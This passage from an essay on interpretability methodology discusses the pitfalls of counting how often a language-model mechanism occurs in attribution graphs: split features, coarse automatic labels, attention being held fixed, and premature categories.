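The classifier also predicts whether a step is wrong without identifying the mechanism behind the mistake. Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause in individual cases. In one, the model had to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied too early. When they switched off a single feature associated with multiplication, the model added first and got the right answer. They describe this as a proof of concept. To count such causes, researchers would need to train a classifier on many similar examples, each confirmed by an intervention.

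### Split features and missing attention

A count also depends on recognising the same mechanism when it involves different features. The twelve "during" prompts had no feature in common, so a count based on one feature would have missed some of them. This problem can get worse as the tools improve, because a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A count based on one of those narrower features would be lower even though the model hadn't changed.

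Counting groups of features by their job helps, but the result depends on the labels. In the test on capitals and similar questions, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* matched groups to expected answers by comparing words. This method missed the match between "Portuguese" and "Portugal" and accepted a false match based on the word "University", so the researchers corrected such cases by hand. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier studies had found.

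The graphs hold attention fixed, which causes a different kind of error. If a graph misses a mechanism for this reason, it will miss it on every prompt, so a larger sample would only make the wrong figure more precise. Birardi and Paulo think that holding attention fixed may explain some of their failed swaps. The correction for missed cases would help if researchers could estimate how often the graphs miss a mechanism this way, but they would need known cases from a method that does cover attention.

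### The risk of counting too early

A count needs fixed categories, and a young field may not yet have the right ones, so Olah and Jermyn's warning about early metrics applies here. For example, the annotation pipeline in the recent tools discards groups that represent grammar, which is reasonable for questions about capitals. Goel and colleagues changed this rule because negation and tone might matter in a supportive reply. In the resulting graph for Gemma-2-2B, signs of distress led into a hub of hedging and negation. The original rule could have removed much of that pattern before anyone saw it.

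Automatic screening carries a similar risk. The instructions for the judge that scored the Wikipedia graphs define what counts as interesting partly through examples from Lindsey and colleagues, including the hidden step through Texas. The instructions also include an open category for anything else worth noting, but a judge given these examples will probably be better at finding similar cases than at noticing something new.

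The objection holds for exploratory research, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts it, since its proposals for statistical testing are not meant for work intended to generate hypotheses. The objection is much weaker once someone has described a mechanism well enough to claim that a model "routinely" uses it, because the category then exists and "routinely" is already a claim about frequency.

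Researchers can also limit the damage from a badly defined category. They can develop their definitions on pilot prompts and then count cases in a new set, keep an "unclear" category, and publish the graphs and intervention results so that others can recount the cases under a better definition. If even a pilot of a few dozen random prompts seems premature, they can write that the mechanism "sometimes" occurs, without estimating a rate.
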